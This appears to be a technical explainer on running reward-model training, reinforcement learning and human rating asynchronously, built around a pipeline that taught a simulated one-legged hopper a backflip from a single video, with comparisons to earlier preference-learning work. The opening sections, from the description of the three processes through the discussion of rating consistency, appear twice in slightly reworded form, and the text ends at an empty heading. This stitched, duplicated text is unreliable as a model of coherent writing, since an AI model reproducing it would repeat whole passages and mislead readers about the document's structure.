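# Running reward-model training, reinforcement learning and human feedback collection asynchronously in one imitation pipeline

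## The three processes and how they feed one another

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, taught the hopper, a one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions in the physics simulator MuJoCo, to do a backflip from a single video. A person compared short clips of the robot with short clips of the video and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. These ratings took the place of a written rule for what counts as a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the ratings, and the robot's controller learned by trial and error to move in ways that earned high predictions. Rating, network training and controller training all ran at the same time, without waiting for one another.

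The controller is a *policy*, a network that takes the robot's current state and returns an action. For the hopper, a state is a list of 11 numbers and an action is a list of 3. Running the policy in the simulator produces a *rollout*, a stretch of behaviour. *Reinforcement learning* gradually changes the policy so that its rollouts collect more *reward*, a number assigned to each step.

Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, but this is hard for a behaviour like a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was much less elegant than one they had trained from human judgements. A *reward model* replaces the hand-written rule. People judge some of the behaviour, a network learns to predict their judgements, and the network's output serves as the reward.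 In the hopper pipeline, the reward model is called the *similarity network* because it predicts similarity ratings.

### From one video to an objective

Write the video as n frames, v_0 to v_{n−1}. The pipeline has to find the robot behaviour that matches it, a sequence o_0 to o_{n−1}, where each o_t joins the robot's state at time t to the action it takes at that time. Gandhi and colleagues state the task as:

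$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} S(v_t, o_t)$$

The similarity function S takes a frame of the video and a piece of robot behaviour and returns a number for how well they match, as a person would judge it.

At the start only the video is known. S is unknown because nobody has written down how people judge a match, and the o's are unknown because they are what the robot is supposed to learn. S can't be trained until a person has some robot behaviour to rate, and the robot can't look for better behaviour without S. To break this circle, the robot starts by taking random actions, and a person rates the results. In the backflip experiment, 200 ratings came from this opening stage and another 150 came later, from the policy's behaviour as it learned.

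The formula compares frame t with the robot's behaviour at the same t, so the robot has to keep pace with the video. A flawless backflip that starts half a second late would score badly on many frames. Reinforcement learning maximises the *return*, the total reward over a rollout (often with later rewards counting for less). If S(v_t, o_t) is the reward at step t, the sum above is the return, so in principle any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

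The raters judged clips of about 0.3 seconds rather than single frames. In a second experiment, the demonstration was a 6-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. The video has 180 frames, and at that frame rate a 0.3-second clip is about nine frames long.

### One clip's path through the loop

The reinforcement learning process runs the policy and records the robot's states and actions. The feedback process cuts a short clip from this recording, such as the 0.3 seconds just after the hopper leaves the ground, and shows it to a rater beside the corresponding part of the demonstration. If the hopper is tipping forwards while the robot in the demonstration is tipping backwards, the rater might give the clip a 2.

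That 2 goes into the training data, along with the demonstration frames and the hopper's states and actions. The third process trains the similarity network on this data, moving its prediction for this pair closer to 2. The updated parameters go back to the reinforcement learning process, which uses them to score new rollouts. Tipping forwards at that moment now earns less reward, so the next policy updates make it less likely.

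The rater compares a video of the robot with the demonstration video. The network also gets the demonstration video but gets only numbers for the robot, and the ratings are its only information about which numbers correspond to which images. The policy can therefore learn from 11 numbers per step, which is much easier than learning from pixels, even though the target is a video.

Gandhi and colleagues updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. TRPO is an *on-policy* method: it learns from rollouts of the current policy and then discards them. An *off-policy* method can also learn from rollouts that an older or different policy produced, so it can store and reuse past rollouts. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that on-policy training is usually more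 stable, while off-policy training makes more use of each rollout.

### The 2017 loop and what the video changed

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already split the work into the same three asynchronous processes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Rollouts flow from reinforcement learning to the raters, the raters' judgements flow to reward-model training, and the reward model's parameters flow back to reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues kept this data flow in the video version but changed the question that the rater answers.

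In the 2017 system a rater saw two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. (The rater could also call a tie, or say that the clips were impossible to compare, in which case the pair was of no further use.) The reward model r then had to explain the choices. If σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, the probability that a person prefers σ¹ is modelled as:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

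Here o is the agent's observation and a is its action. Only the difference between the two clips' summed rewards matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every step changes nothing if the clips are the same length. Comparisons, unlike ratings on a fixed scale from 1 to 5, therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues had to set it afterwards by normalising the output.

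It is less clear whether that makes ratings the better choice. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robots such as the hopper. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue for ratings in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because a comparison carries one bit of information and a rater who sees two terrible clips cannot report that both are terrible. Their participants also found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

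Consistency is still a concern. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated rollouts of the hopper, a simulated arm or both. They could choose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to rollouts with about the same environment reward, although some of this variation may reflect real preferences that the environment reward doesn't capture.

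The video version may suffer less from this, since raters judge against a demonstration clip on the same screen and don't have to invent a standard. This seems plausible to me, but Gandhi and colleagues report no test of it.

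## The three processes and how they feed one another

*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from a single video. The robot, called the hopper, has one leg and moves in two dimensions in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Researchers often use it to test programs that learn to control a body. A person watched short clips of the robot next to short clips of the video and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict those ratings, and the robot's controller learned by trial and error to move in ways that earned high predictions. The pipeline contained no rule for what counts as a backflip. Rating, network training and controller training all ran at the same time, without pausing for one another.

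The controller is a *policy*, a network that takes the robot's current state and returns an action. For the hopper, a state is a list of 11 numbers and an action is a list of 3. Running the policy in the simulator produces a *rollout*, a stretch of behaviour. *Reinforcement learning* gradually changes the policy so that its rollouts receive more *reward*, a number assigned to each step.

Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, which is hard for a behaviour like a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was much less elegant than one they had trained from human judgements. A *reward model* replaces the hand-written rule. People judge some of the behaviour, a network learns to predict their judgements, and the network's output serves as the reward.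 In the hopper pipeline, the reward model is called the *similarity network* because it predicts similarity ratings.

### From one video to an objective

Write the video as n frames, v_0 to v_{n−1}. The pipeline has to find the robot behaviour that matches it, a sequence o_0 to o_{n−1}, where each o_t joins the robot's state at time t to its action at that time. Gandhi and colleagues state the task as:

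$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} S(v_t, o_t)$$

The similarity function S takes a frame of the video and a piece of robot behaviour, and returns a number for how well a person would judge them to match.

At the start, only the video is known. S is unknown because nobody has written down how people judge a match, and the o's are unknown because they are what the robot is supposed to learn. Learning S requires robot behaviour for people to rate, but finding better behaviour requires S. The pipeline therefore starts by having the robot take random actions and a person rate the results. In the backflip experiment, 200 ratings came from this opening stage and another 150 came later, from the behaviour of the policy as it learned.

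The formula compares frame t with the robot's behaviour at the same t, so the robot has to keep pace with the video. A flawless backflip that starts half a second late would score badly on many frames. Reinforcement learning maximises the *return*, the total reward over a rollout (often with later rewards counting for less). If S(v_t, o_t) is the reward at step t, the sum above is the return, so in principle any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

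The raters judged clips of about 0.3 seconds rather than single frames. In a second experiment, the demonstration was a 6-second, 180-frame YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. At that frame rate, a clip is about nine frames long.

### One clip's path through the loop

For example, the reinforcement learning process runs the policy and records the robot's states and actions, including 0.3 seconds in which the hopper has just left the ground. The feedback process cuts out this piece and shows it to a rater as a short clip beside the corresponding piece of the demonstration. The hopper is tipping forwards while the robot in the demonstration tips backwards, so the rater gives it a 2.

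That score of 2 goes into the training data with the demonstration frames and the hopper's states and actions. The process that trains the similarity network then moves the network's prediction for this pair closer to 2. The updated parameters go back to the reinforcement learning process, which uses them to score new rollouts. Tipping forwards at that moment now gets a lower reward, so the next policy updates should make it rarer.

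The rater compares one video with another, but the network receives video only for the demonstration and 11 numbers per step for the robot. The ratings are its only evidence of which numbers correspond to which images. This lets the policy learn from those numbers, which is much easier than learning from pixels, even though the target is a video.

Gandhi and colleagues updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. TRPO is an *on-policy* method: it learns from rollouts of the current policy and then discards them. An *off-policy* method can also learn from rollouts that an older or different policy produced, so it can store and reuse past rollouts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training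 gets more out of each rollout.

### The 2017 loop and what the video changed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already split the work into the same three asynchronous processes. Rollouts go from reinforcement learning to the raters, the raters' judgements go to reward-model training, and the reward model's parameters go back to reinforcement learning. The later video version by Gandhi and colleagues kept this structure but changed the question that raters answer.

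In the 2017 system a rater saw two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The rater could also call a tie, or mark the clips as impossible to compare, and the system dropped pairs of that last sort. The reward model r then had to explain the choices. With σ¹ and σ² for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers σ¹ is:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

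Here o is only what the agent observes, and a is its action. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding 10 to the reward of every step doesn't change it when the clips are of equal length. Comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, whereas a rating from 1 to 5 has a set scale. Christiano and colleagues fixed the zero point afterwards by normalising the reward model's output.

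It is less clear whether that makes ratings the better choice. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially on simulated robot tasks like the hopper. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue for ratings in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because a comparison carries one bit of information and gives a rater no way to report that both clips are terrible. Their participants also found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

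Consistency is still a concern. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated rollouts of the hopper, a simulated arm or both, and chose how many rating classes to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to rollouts that the environment's own reward scored about the same, although some of that may reflect real preferences that the built-in reward doesn't capture. The video version may have less of this problem, since raters judge every rollout against a demonstration clip on the same screen and don't have to invent a standard, but Gandhi and colleagues report no test of this.

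Using a video also changed how the goal was specified. In 2017 the goal was given in the raters' instructions, where contractors read that the hopper should above all move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The reward model received only the agent's observations and actions. The similarity network takes the demonstration as an input, so in principle a new video yields a new reward from the same network. In practice it also took more ratings, and Gandhi and colleagues collected 55 new ones when they moved from backflips to hopping.

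### Why the processes run separately

People answer queries slowly. Christiano's contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query on average. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar rate of 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, the backflip experiment's 350 labels would take 28 minutes to collect.

These figures are for comparisons. Neither Gandhi's paper nor its conference version, *Learning Behaviors from a Single Video Demonstration Using Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019), reports how long a rating took. Ratings may well be faster, since White and colleagues measured about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons. But their participants rated one clip at a time on other tasks, with no demonstration to look at, so this is only a rough guide.

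The simulator works at a very different pace. OpenAI reports that its hopper backflip took about 900 comparisons, under an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. That comes to more than four and a half minutes of robot behaviour per comparison.

Reward-model training also runs at its own rate. In Christiano's Atari experiments, it processed roughly one label for every ten steps of reinforcement learning, over runs of 50 million steps. There were 5,500 labels, so each one must have been used several hundred times.

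If the three processes had to wait for one another, the fastest would be idle much of the time. An Atari run in the 2017 work took about a day of computing and about five hours of human labour. If reinforcement learning had to stop for every label, either training would stop whenever the raters went home, or the raters would have to be available for a whole day to do five hours of work. Kaufmann and colleagues make it one of their criteria for the field that the human does not block the agent and does not need to be present all the time.

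Contractors can also end up waiting for clips. Christiano instructs them to wait a minute and refresh the page when the server runs out, which sometimes happens.

### Three delays

Because the processes run separately, anything they pass to one another is slightly out of date when it arrives. The invented timeline below follows one clip and one batch of rollouts. The policy updates every 5,000 environment steps.

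| Environment step | Policy version | Newest similarity network | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 8 | 3 | The policy makes clip A |
| 50,000 | 10 | 3 | A new batch of rollouts begins, with network 3 scoring it |
| 51,000 | 10 | 3 | A person rates clip A |
| 54,000 | 10 | 4 | Training uses the rating and produces network 4 |
| 55,000 | 10 | 4 | The batch is complete and the next policy update starts |

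*Rating age* is the number of environment steps between when a clip is made and when its rating is used in training. For clip A, it is 54,000 − 42,000 = 12,000 steps. The rating is as accurate as when it was given, since clip A's resemblance to the video hasn't changed. But the policy is now two versions newer and may no longer behave as it did in the clip.

*Reward lag* is the number of versions between the similarity network that scored a rollout and the newest one. Network 3 scored the batch that finishes at step 55,000, and network 4 already exists, so the lag is one version. The learner can remove this lag by scoring the stored rollouts again with the newest network before it updates the policy.

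*Policy lag* is the number of policy updates between the version that produced a rollout and the version being trained on it. Policy 10 produced the batch and is now training on it, so the lag is zero. If a second, slower machine picked up policy 8 and returns its rollout only at step 55,000, when policy 10 is training, that rollout has a lag of two. Scoring it again doesn't reduce the lag, because policy 8 chose the actions.

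Recent work on language models uses the same measure. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines the lag as the learner's current version number minus that of the version that generated the data. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also count lag in learner updates, but they distinguish it from *policy drift*, which is how much the two policies' choices differ. The distinction is useful for the hopper too, because two small updates can change the policy less than one large one.

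*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) splits the lag into the part that builds up while a rollout is being generated and the part that builds up while it waits to be used. The age of a rating splits similarly. Clip A waited 9,000 steps for a person and 3,000 for the network.

In these language-model papers, however, "asynchronous" refers only to overlap inside reinforcement learning, where some machines generate rollouts while another updates the policy. In the work of Christiano and of Gandhi, the overlap is between reinforcement learning, human rating and reward-model training. A pipeline can have either kind without the other. TRPO in its ordinary form has no policy lag, so the main problems for a hopper pipeline built on it are old ratings and outdated rewards.

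### Asynchronous is more than online

In online collection, people label behaviour over the course of the policy's training instead of labelling everything beforehand. The three processes do not have to run at the same time. A pipeline can train the policy for a while, stop to collect labels, train the reward model and then resume training the policy. The generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues give alternates in this way.

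Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on labels from the start of a run did poorly and sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. This is a good reason to collect labels throughout the run, but not to prefer an asynchronous pipeline to an alternating one, which would also have kept collecting labels.

A nominally alternating schedule doesn't guarantee fresh ratings either. Ibarz and colleagues held the reward model fixed during each round of 100,000 agent steps and trained it between rounds, so there was no reward lag within a round. Labels from simulated raters arrived straight after each round, but human raters labelled clips only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. A clip could therefore be about 1.2 million steps old before its label reached the reward model.

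## Training the similarity network as ratings arrive

A hopper run supplies about 350 ratings, and more than half of them are for clips of a robot moving at random. The similarity network has to learn what a good backflip looks like from these ratings while the policy is already training on its predictions.

### The network step by step

The network has two branches, one for the video and one for the robot. The video branch passes a demonstration frame through VGGNet, an image-recognition network already trained on photographs, and takes the output of its last fully connected layer, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. (In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.) The robot branch passes the hopper's 11 state numbers and 3 action numbers through two fully connected layers with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

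The network then joins the two lists end to end and passes them through another fully connected layer and a softmax layer. The softmax turns five scores, z_1 to z_5, into probabilities for the five possible ratings:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp z_c}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \exp z_j}$$

If the rater gave the rating y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. For example, if the rating was 2 and the network assigned it a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30. Raising that probability to 0.50 lowers the loss to 0.69. Gandhi and colleagues reduce this loss by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples.

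Cross-entropy treats the ratings as five unordered categories. If the true rating is 4 and p_4 is 0.3, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on 5 or on 1, although predicting 1 is a much worse mistake than predicting 5.

With the pre-trained branch, the network doesn't have to learn visual features from a few hundred ratings. The branch also needs little computation if VGGNet's weights stay fixed, because the video never changes and the program can compute each frame's features once and store them. How much the branch helps is uncertain. Ibarz and colleagues found only slight gains on a few games when they put pre-trained image layers into their Atari reward model, but they had thousands of labels, and the hopper pipeline has far fewer.

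People rate whole clips, but the network learns to predict a rating for each pair of video frame and robot observation. A clip of about nine frames therefore yields about nine training examples, all labelled with the rating from one human judgement. If the hopper matches the video for six frames and then drifts off, the later frames get the same rating as the earlier ones. A single frame also can't show whether the robot in the video is rising or falling. The hopper's state includes velocities, so the network may have to match a moving robot to an ambiguous still image.

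### Starting from random behaviour

The network needs some training before the policy can use it. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model for 200 passes over the first labels before reinforcement learning began, because a policy that learns from an untrained reward model may learn bad behaviour and never unlearn it.

A large share of the ratings in Gandhi's pipeline are of random behaviour: 200 of 350 in the main backflip experiment, 200 of 365 with the YouTube video and 30 of 55 for hopping. In Christiano's experiments, a quarter of the comparisons for the simulated robots came from an untrained policy, as did 500 of the 5,500 for the Atari agents.

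Most of the random clips get a 1, and each higher rating is rarer than the one below it, because random actions seldom produce anything like a backflip. The few high ratings probably come from moments that are easy to imitate, such as when the robot in the video is still standing upright. If so, the network starts with some examples of good standing but very few of good flipping.

Later work on ratings has the same problem. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) report that performance sometimes falls as the number of rating classes rises. They blame uneven class sizes, since most rating happens early, when the policy is still close to random. They gather their first clips over 32,000 steps with a reward for exploration, which should give raters more variety than purely random actions.

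Ibarz and colleagues avoided random clips by first training the policy to imitate human players. This training needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't contain.

Another option is to start from a network trained on a related task. For hopping, Gandhi and colleagues compared a new similarity network with one already trained on backflip ratings, and gave each 55 hopping ratings. The agent with the new network reached a maximum hopping reward of 433.28, compared with 767.16 for the agent with the backflip network. An agent trained on a hand-written hopping reward reached 1,006.89. Both tasks involve jumping with the same robot, so a less similar task might help less.

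### The accuracy test

To choose a training method, Gandhi and colleagues collected 400 ratings of randomly generated hopper clips. They used 200 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and tried five variants:

| Variant | F1, ratings 4–5 (%) | F1, ratings 3–5 (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform sampling | 6.97 | 13.46 | 42.89 | 54.22 |
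| Equal class sampling | 18.81 | 13.64 | 39.28 | 47.66 |
| Class weights | 5.26 | 14.14 | 38.11 | 52.05 |
| Equal sampling and class weights | 4.66 | 12.79 | 38.16 | 49.05 |
| Equal sampling and an extra layer | 22.68 | 17.42 | 41.67 | 52.45 |

Uniform sampling draws training examples in proportion to how often they occur, so most examples in each batch have low ratings. Equal class sampling fills each batch with the same number of examples from every rating. Class weights don't change the batches but increase the loss for mistakes on rare ratings. The last variant adds a fully connected layer before the softmax.

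The F1 score measures how well the network picks out the high ratings. It combines precision P, the share of examples predicted as high that really are high, with recall R, the share of truly high examples that the network finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A network that always predicts 1 can have good accuracy on these data, but its F1 score for high ratings is zero. It would also be useless as a reward, since it would score every behaviour the same. The best F1 score for ratings 4 and 5, 22.68%, is still low. If precision and recall were equal, fewer than a quarter of the network's high predictions would be right, and it would miss more than three-quarters of the highly rated clips.

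High ratings matter more as the policy improves. Early in training, nearly everything is poor, and the policy can make progress if the network distinguishes a 1 from a 2. Later, the policy produces partial backflips that deserve a 3 or a 4, and the network must distinguish between those for the policy to keep improving. Gandhi and colleagues chose equal sampling with the extra layer, which lowers test accuracy by 1.2 points but gives a much higher F1 score.

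This is a sensible choice, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about 900 frame pairs, nine from each of the 100 test clips (for example, 42.89% is 386 out of 900). Frames from the same clip share a rating, so the effective sample size is closer to 100, which gives an accuracy near 43% a standard error of about five percentage points. The accuracies are also averages of only two training runs.

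The F1 scores depend on even fewer clips. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many clips received each rating. Suppose the counts for ratings 1 to 5 in a set of 100 were 50, 25, 13, 8 and 4. Only 12 clips would have a 4 or a 5, and finding one more of them would raise recall by about eight percentage points. With these counts, always predicting 1 would be right 50% of the time and beat all five variants on test accuracy.

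The class-weight result is another sign of noise. If the weights are inversely proportional to the class sizes, weighting and equal sampling have the same average effect on the gradient. Yet the F1 score for ratings 4 and 5 is 5.26% with weighting and 18.81% with equal sampling. Differences in the chosen weights or in how training proceeded could explain some of this gap, but so could chance.

Gandhi and colleagues describe most of the chosen network's errors as near misses, but it was off by three points on 4.56% of the samples and by four on 3.56%. A four-point error means the network either predicted 5 for a true 1, which rewards the worst behaviour as if it were the best, or predicted 1 for a true 5, which misses a success. They don't report how many errors were of each kind. More seriously, every clip in the test came from random actions, so the results don't measure accuracy on a trained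 policy's behaviour, which the network has to score for most of the run.

### From five probabilities to one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number per step, but the softmax produces five probabilities. Gandhi and colleagues use the predicted rating as the reward, without specifying how they get it from the probabilities. There are two obvious ways, and they can disagree badly:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
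|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The most likely rating is 1. The expected rating, Σ c·p_c, is 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.80 + 1.50 = 3.05.

Now suppose that a new version of the network moves 0.06 of the probability from rating 1 to rating 5. The most likely rating jumps from 1 to 5, while the expected rating rises only to 3.29. The expected rating is therefore the safer choice when the network keeps changing during policy training. It also rewards improvements too small to change the most likely rating. However, it gives the same reward when the network puts all the probability on 3 as when it splits the probability equally between 1 and 5.

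Equal class sampling distorts the expected rating because the network trains on every rating equally often. For a pair that gives no useful evidence, an ideal network would assign each rating a probability of 0.2, making the expected rating 3.0, while the average rating in the invented counts above is 1.91. Behaviour unlike anything in the data could therefore receive a higher reward than behaviour that a person would rate 2. Multiplying each probability by that rating's real frequency and rescaling the results to sum to 1 corrects for this. The real frequencies change as the policy improves, so the correction has to be updated too.

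White and colleagues avoid the conversion by predicting the reward first and deriving the rating from it. Their network gives each step a reward and adds these up over the clip, and the program rescales the sums to lie between 0 and 1. It then divides this range into rating classes. If R̃ is a clip's rescaled sum, and class i lies between the boundaries R̄_i and R̄_{i+1}, its probability is:

$$Q_i = \frac{\exp[-k(\tilde R-\bar R_i)(\tilde R-\bar R_{i+1})]}{\sum_j \exp[-k(\tilde R-\bar R_j)(\tilde R-\bar R_{j+1})]}$$

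The product in the exponent is negative only when R̃ lies between a class's two boundaries, so the class whose boundaries contain R̃ gets the highest probability. The constant k controls how sharply the probability falls outside those boundaries. The program sets the boundaries from the number of clips given each rating. If a person gave six of ten clips the lowest rating, the first boundary lies halfway between the sixth- and seventh-lowest sums.

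This method preserves the order of the ratings and gives a continuous reward, and the boundaries adapt as better clips arrive. But the rescaling depends on the highest and lowest sums in the data, so one extreme clip can compress all the others into a narrow range. White's reward model also has no video input, so the hopper pipeline would have to add one.

A builder could also train the network to output the score directly with a squared-error loss. Christiano and colleagues tried something similar with each clip's true total reward, and on simulated robots it worked much worse than predicting comparisons. They suspect this was because the scale of the rewards varied widely. Ratings from 1 to 5 don't have that problem, so their result is weak evidence against direct regression here.

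### The reward depends on the position in the video

The network scores the robot against frame v_t, so the same state and action can receive different rewards at different times. An upright hopper matches a frame in which the demonstrator is standing, but should score badly if it is still upright half a second later, when the demonstrator is upside down.

The hopper's usual state contains its height, its angles and their velocities, but not the time. Gandhi and colleagues don't mention giving the policy the frame number. Without it, the same state can correspond to several frames of the video, and the policy may learn an action that is a compromise between them.

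A backflip partly hides this problem, because the body's angle and velocity show roughly how far the flip has gone. In their experiment, the hopper diverged from the demonstration around frame 90 and was close to it again by frames 120 and 135. They attribute such gaps to rapid successive movements in the video. A policy that can't observe its place in the video might also produce similar gaps, and their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

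A simple fix is to add t/n, the fraction of the video that has passed, to the policy's input. Any network that estimates future reward also needs t/n, because that reward depends on the position in the video.

### All ratings or only recent ones

After the opening stage, ratings of the policy's own behaviour start to arrive, and Gandhi and colleagues use them to refine the network. They don't describe how they mix old and new ratings or how much they train on each.

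Christiano's Atari system kept only the last 3,000 labels and looped over them continuously, so that new labels would carry enough weight once the total became large and the policy's behaviour had changed. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and sampled them uniformly. Keeping every label is also standard in theory. In the online method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round adds a new comparison and then fits the reward model to all comparisons so far.

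With 350 ratings, a 3,000-label limit would never take effect. Deleting old ratings would also discard information that is still correct. Without the early ratings of 1, the network might stop giving low scores to falling over, and the policy could return to it.

For the hopper, the 200 random clips still make up 57% of the data at the end of the run, so sampling ratings uniformly would train the network mostly on behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Sampling each rating class equally already reduces this problem, because it cuts ratings of 1 to a fifth of each batch. A builder could also reserve, say, half of each batch for ratings of recent behaviour.

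But equal sampling repeats the rare ratings often. If only eight of the first 200 clips are rated 5, those eight fill a fifth of every batch. By the time the network has processed 10,000 clips, each clip rated 5 has appeared 250 times, while each of 100 clips rated 1 has appeared only 20 times. The network may then memorise those eight clips instead of learning what makes a match good. The best remedy is new clips rated 5 from an improving policy.

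### How much training each rating can bear

Training that doesn't wait for raters can easily outpace them. Christiano and colleagues report that their Atari reward model processed one label per ten agent steps. At that pace, a hopper network with 350 ratings would complete a pass over its data every 3,500 steps. If the rater stopped and the robot continued for another million steps, the network would make about 285 more passes over the same ratings, with no new information about the rater's judgement.

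Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model much more. After each round of 100,000 agent steps, they trained it on 6,250 batches of 16 labelled pairs, or one labelled pair per agent step. Over a full run with 6,800 labels, they used each label more than 7,000 times on average. By the end, their labelling rate had fallen to about one-eleventh of its initial level while the training per round stayed the same, so the training per new label had grown about elevenfold.

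Repetition on this scale needs strong protection against overfitting. Both systems used an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and adjusted its strength automatically. They held out about 37% (1/e) of the labels for validation. The penalty increased when the ratio of validation loss to training loss rose above 1.5 and decreased when the ratio fell below 1.1. In Ibarz's version, each training step could change the penalty by 0.1%, enough to double it in about 700 steps.

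Holding out 37% of 350 ratings would leave a single network with only about 221 to train on. Christiano's ensemble leaves fewer ratings unused. It had three reward models, each trained on a sample drawn with replacement and as large as the full set of labels. Each sample omits about 1/e (37%) of the labels on average, but each model misses a different set, so only about 5% are missing from all three. The reward is the average of the three models' separately normalised outputs. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble, partly because it slowed the reward-model updates. The hopper network is small, so this should be less of a concern.

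In the video version, all frames from one clip have to go in the same set, either training or validation. If seven frames of a clip are in the training set and two are in the validation set, the network can do well on those two by remembering the clip. The validation set also needs recent ratings, because doing well on random behaviour is only weak evidence that the network will do well on the current policy's behaviour.

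Both Atari systems also allowed for careless labels by assuming that 10% of the answers were random. With five possible ratings, the same assumption means replacing p_c with 0.9p_c + 0.02. This limits the loss on any one rating to about 3.9, so a mistaken rating affects the network less, however often it is reused in training.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is another common protection against overfitting. Rose and colleagues found that it improved performance in all but one of their test cases, though a badly chosen dropout rate could make performance much worse. On a simulated running robot, two hidden layers did better than three, and they suspect that the larger network overfitted. Gandhi, however, found that an extra layer helped. Rose's ratings were simulated and her networks didn't process video, so a builder would do better to test the network's size again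 than to copy either choice.

### One pass or many

Recent work on language models offers a very different approach. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters on choices between pairs of its responses. They compared several ways of updating the reward model:

- The offline version collected all choices from the initial policy, trained the reward model and then trained the policy.
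- The periodic version collected 400 batches of 64 choices at a time. After each period it trained a new reward model and a new policy from their original starting points, using all choices so far.
- The online version updated the existing reward model after every 64 choices and immediately used it to update the policy.

The periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one. A fourth version, which also selected the most informative response pairs to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version with 200,000. This tenfold saving did not come from frequent updates alone.

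The online version updates the main reward model once for each batch of choices and doesn't reuse old batches. This avoids endless repetition, but it probably wouldn't suit the hopper. Asghari's reward model starts from a large pre-trained language model, whereas the robot branch of the similarity network starts from random weights, and one pass over 350 ratings would train it very little. Another model also simulated the raters in this experiment and answered at once, so the experiment didn't test the online version with slow or absent raters.

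Training from scratch on all ratings, as in the periodic version, takes a lot of compute for a language model but should take little for the hopper if the program has stored the video features. Starting over also removes any lasting effect of early overfitting. However, two networks with different random starting weights may disagree about behaviour that few ratings cover, so the reward could jump from one version to the next. Continuing from the existing weights makes the reward change more smoothly between versions.

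Asghari and colleagues also reduce the size of an ensemble by attaching 100 small output networks to one shared network, which adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. For the hopper, several small output layers could share the same video and robot branches.

### When to publish a new version

Publishing a version means sending its parameters to the reinforcement learning process. There is no agreed standard for when to do this. Ibarz and colleagues published after each round of 6,250 batches, and Asghari and colleagues after every batch of choices. Both followed a schedule and didn't require the new version to pass a test first.

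Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a separate reward model can be evaluated without running the policy, so the trainer can compare the new version with the published one on held-out ratings of recent clips, looking at the high ratings separately. With 50 such clips and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error is about seven percentage points. The comparison can reveal that a version is much worse, but it can't reliably show which of two similar versions is better.

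Checks that need no ratings are therefore worth adding. The trainer can run both versions on the same few hundred stored clips and measure how much the rewards change. A large change after a few new ratings suggests overfitting or a fault, and nearly identical rewards for all clips suggest that the network is predicting the same class for every clip. Normalising the rewards can hide a harmless shift in their average, so it is best to compare the clips' ranking too.

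Holding back a version increases the reward lag, because the policy keeps training on the old one. For the hopper, a reasonable rule is to consider a new version after every 10 or 20 ratings and publish it unless one of these checks fails. No experiment has tested this rule, and the right interval depends on how quickly the policy changes.

### Updates without new ratings

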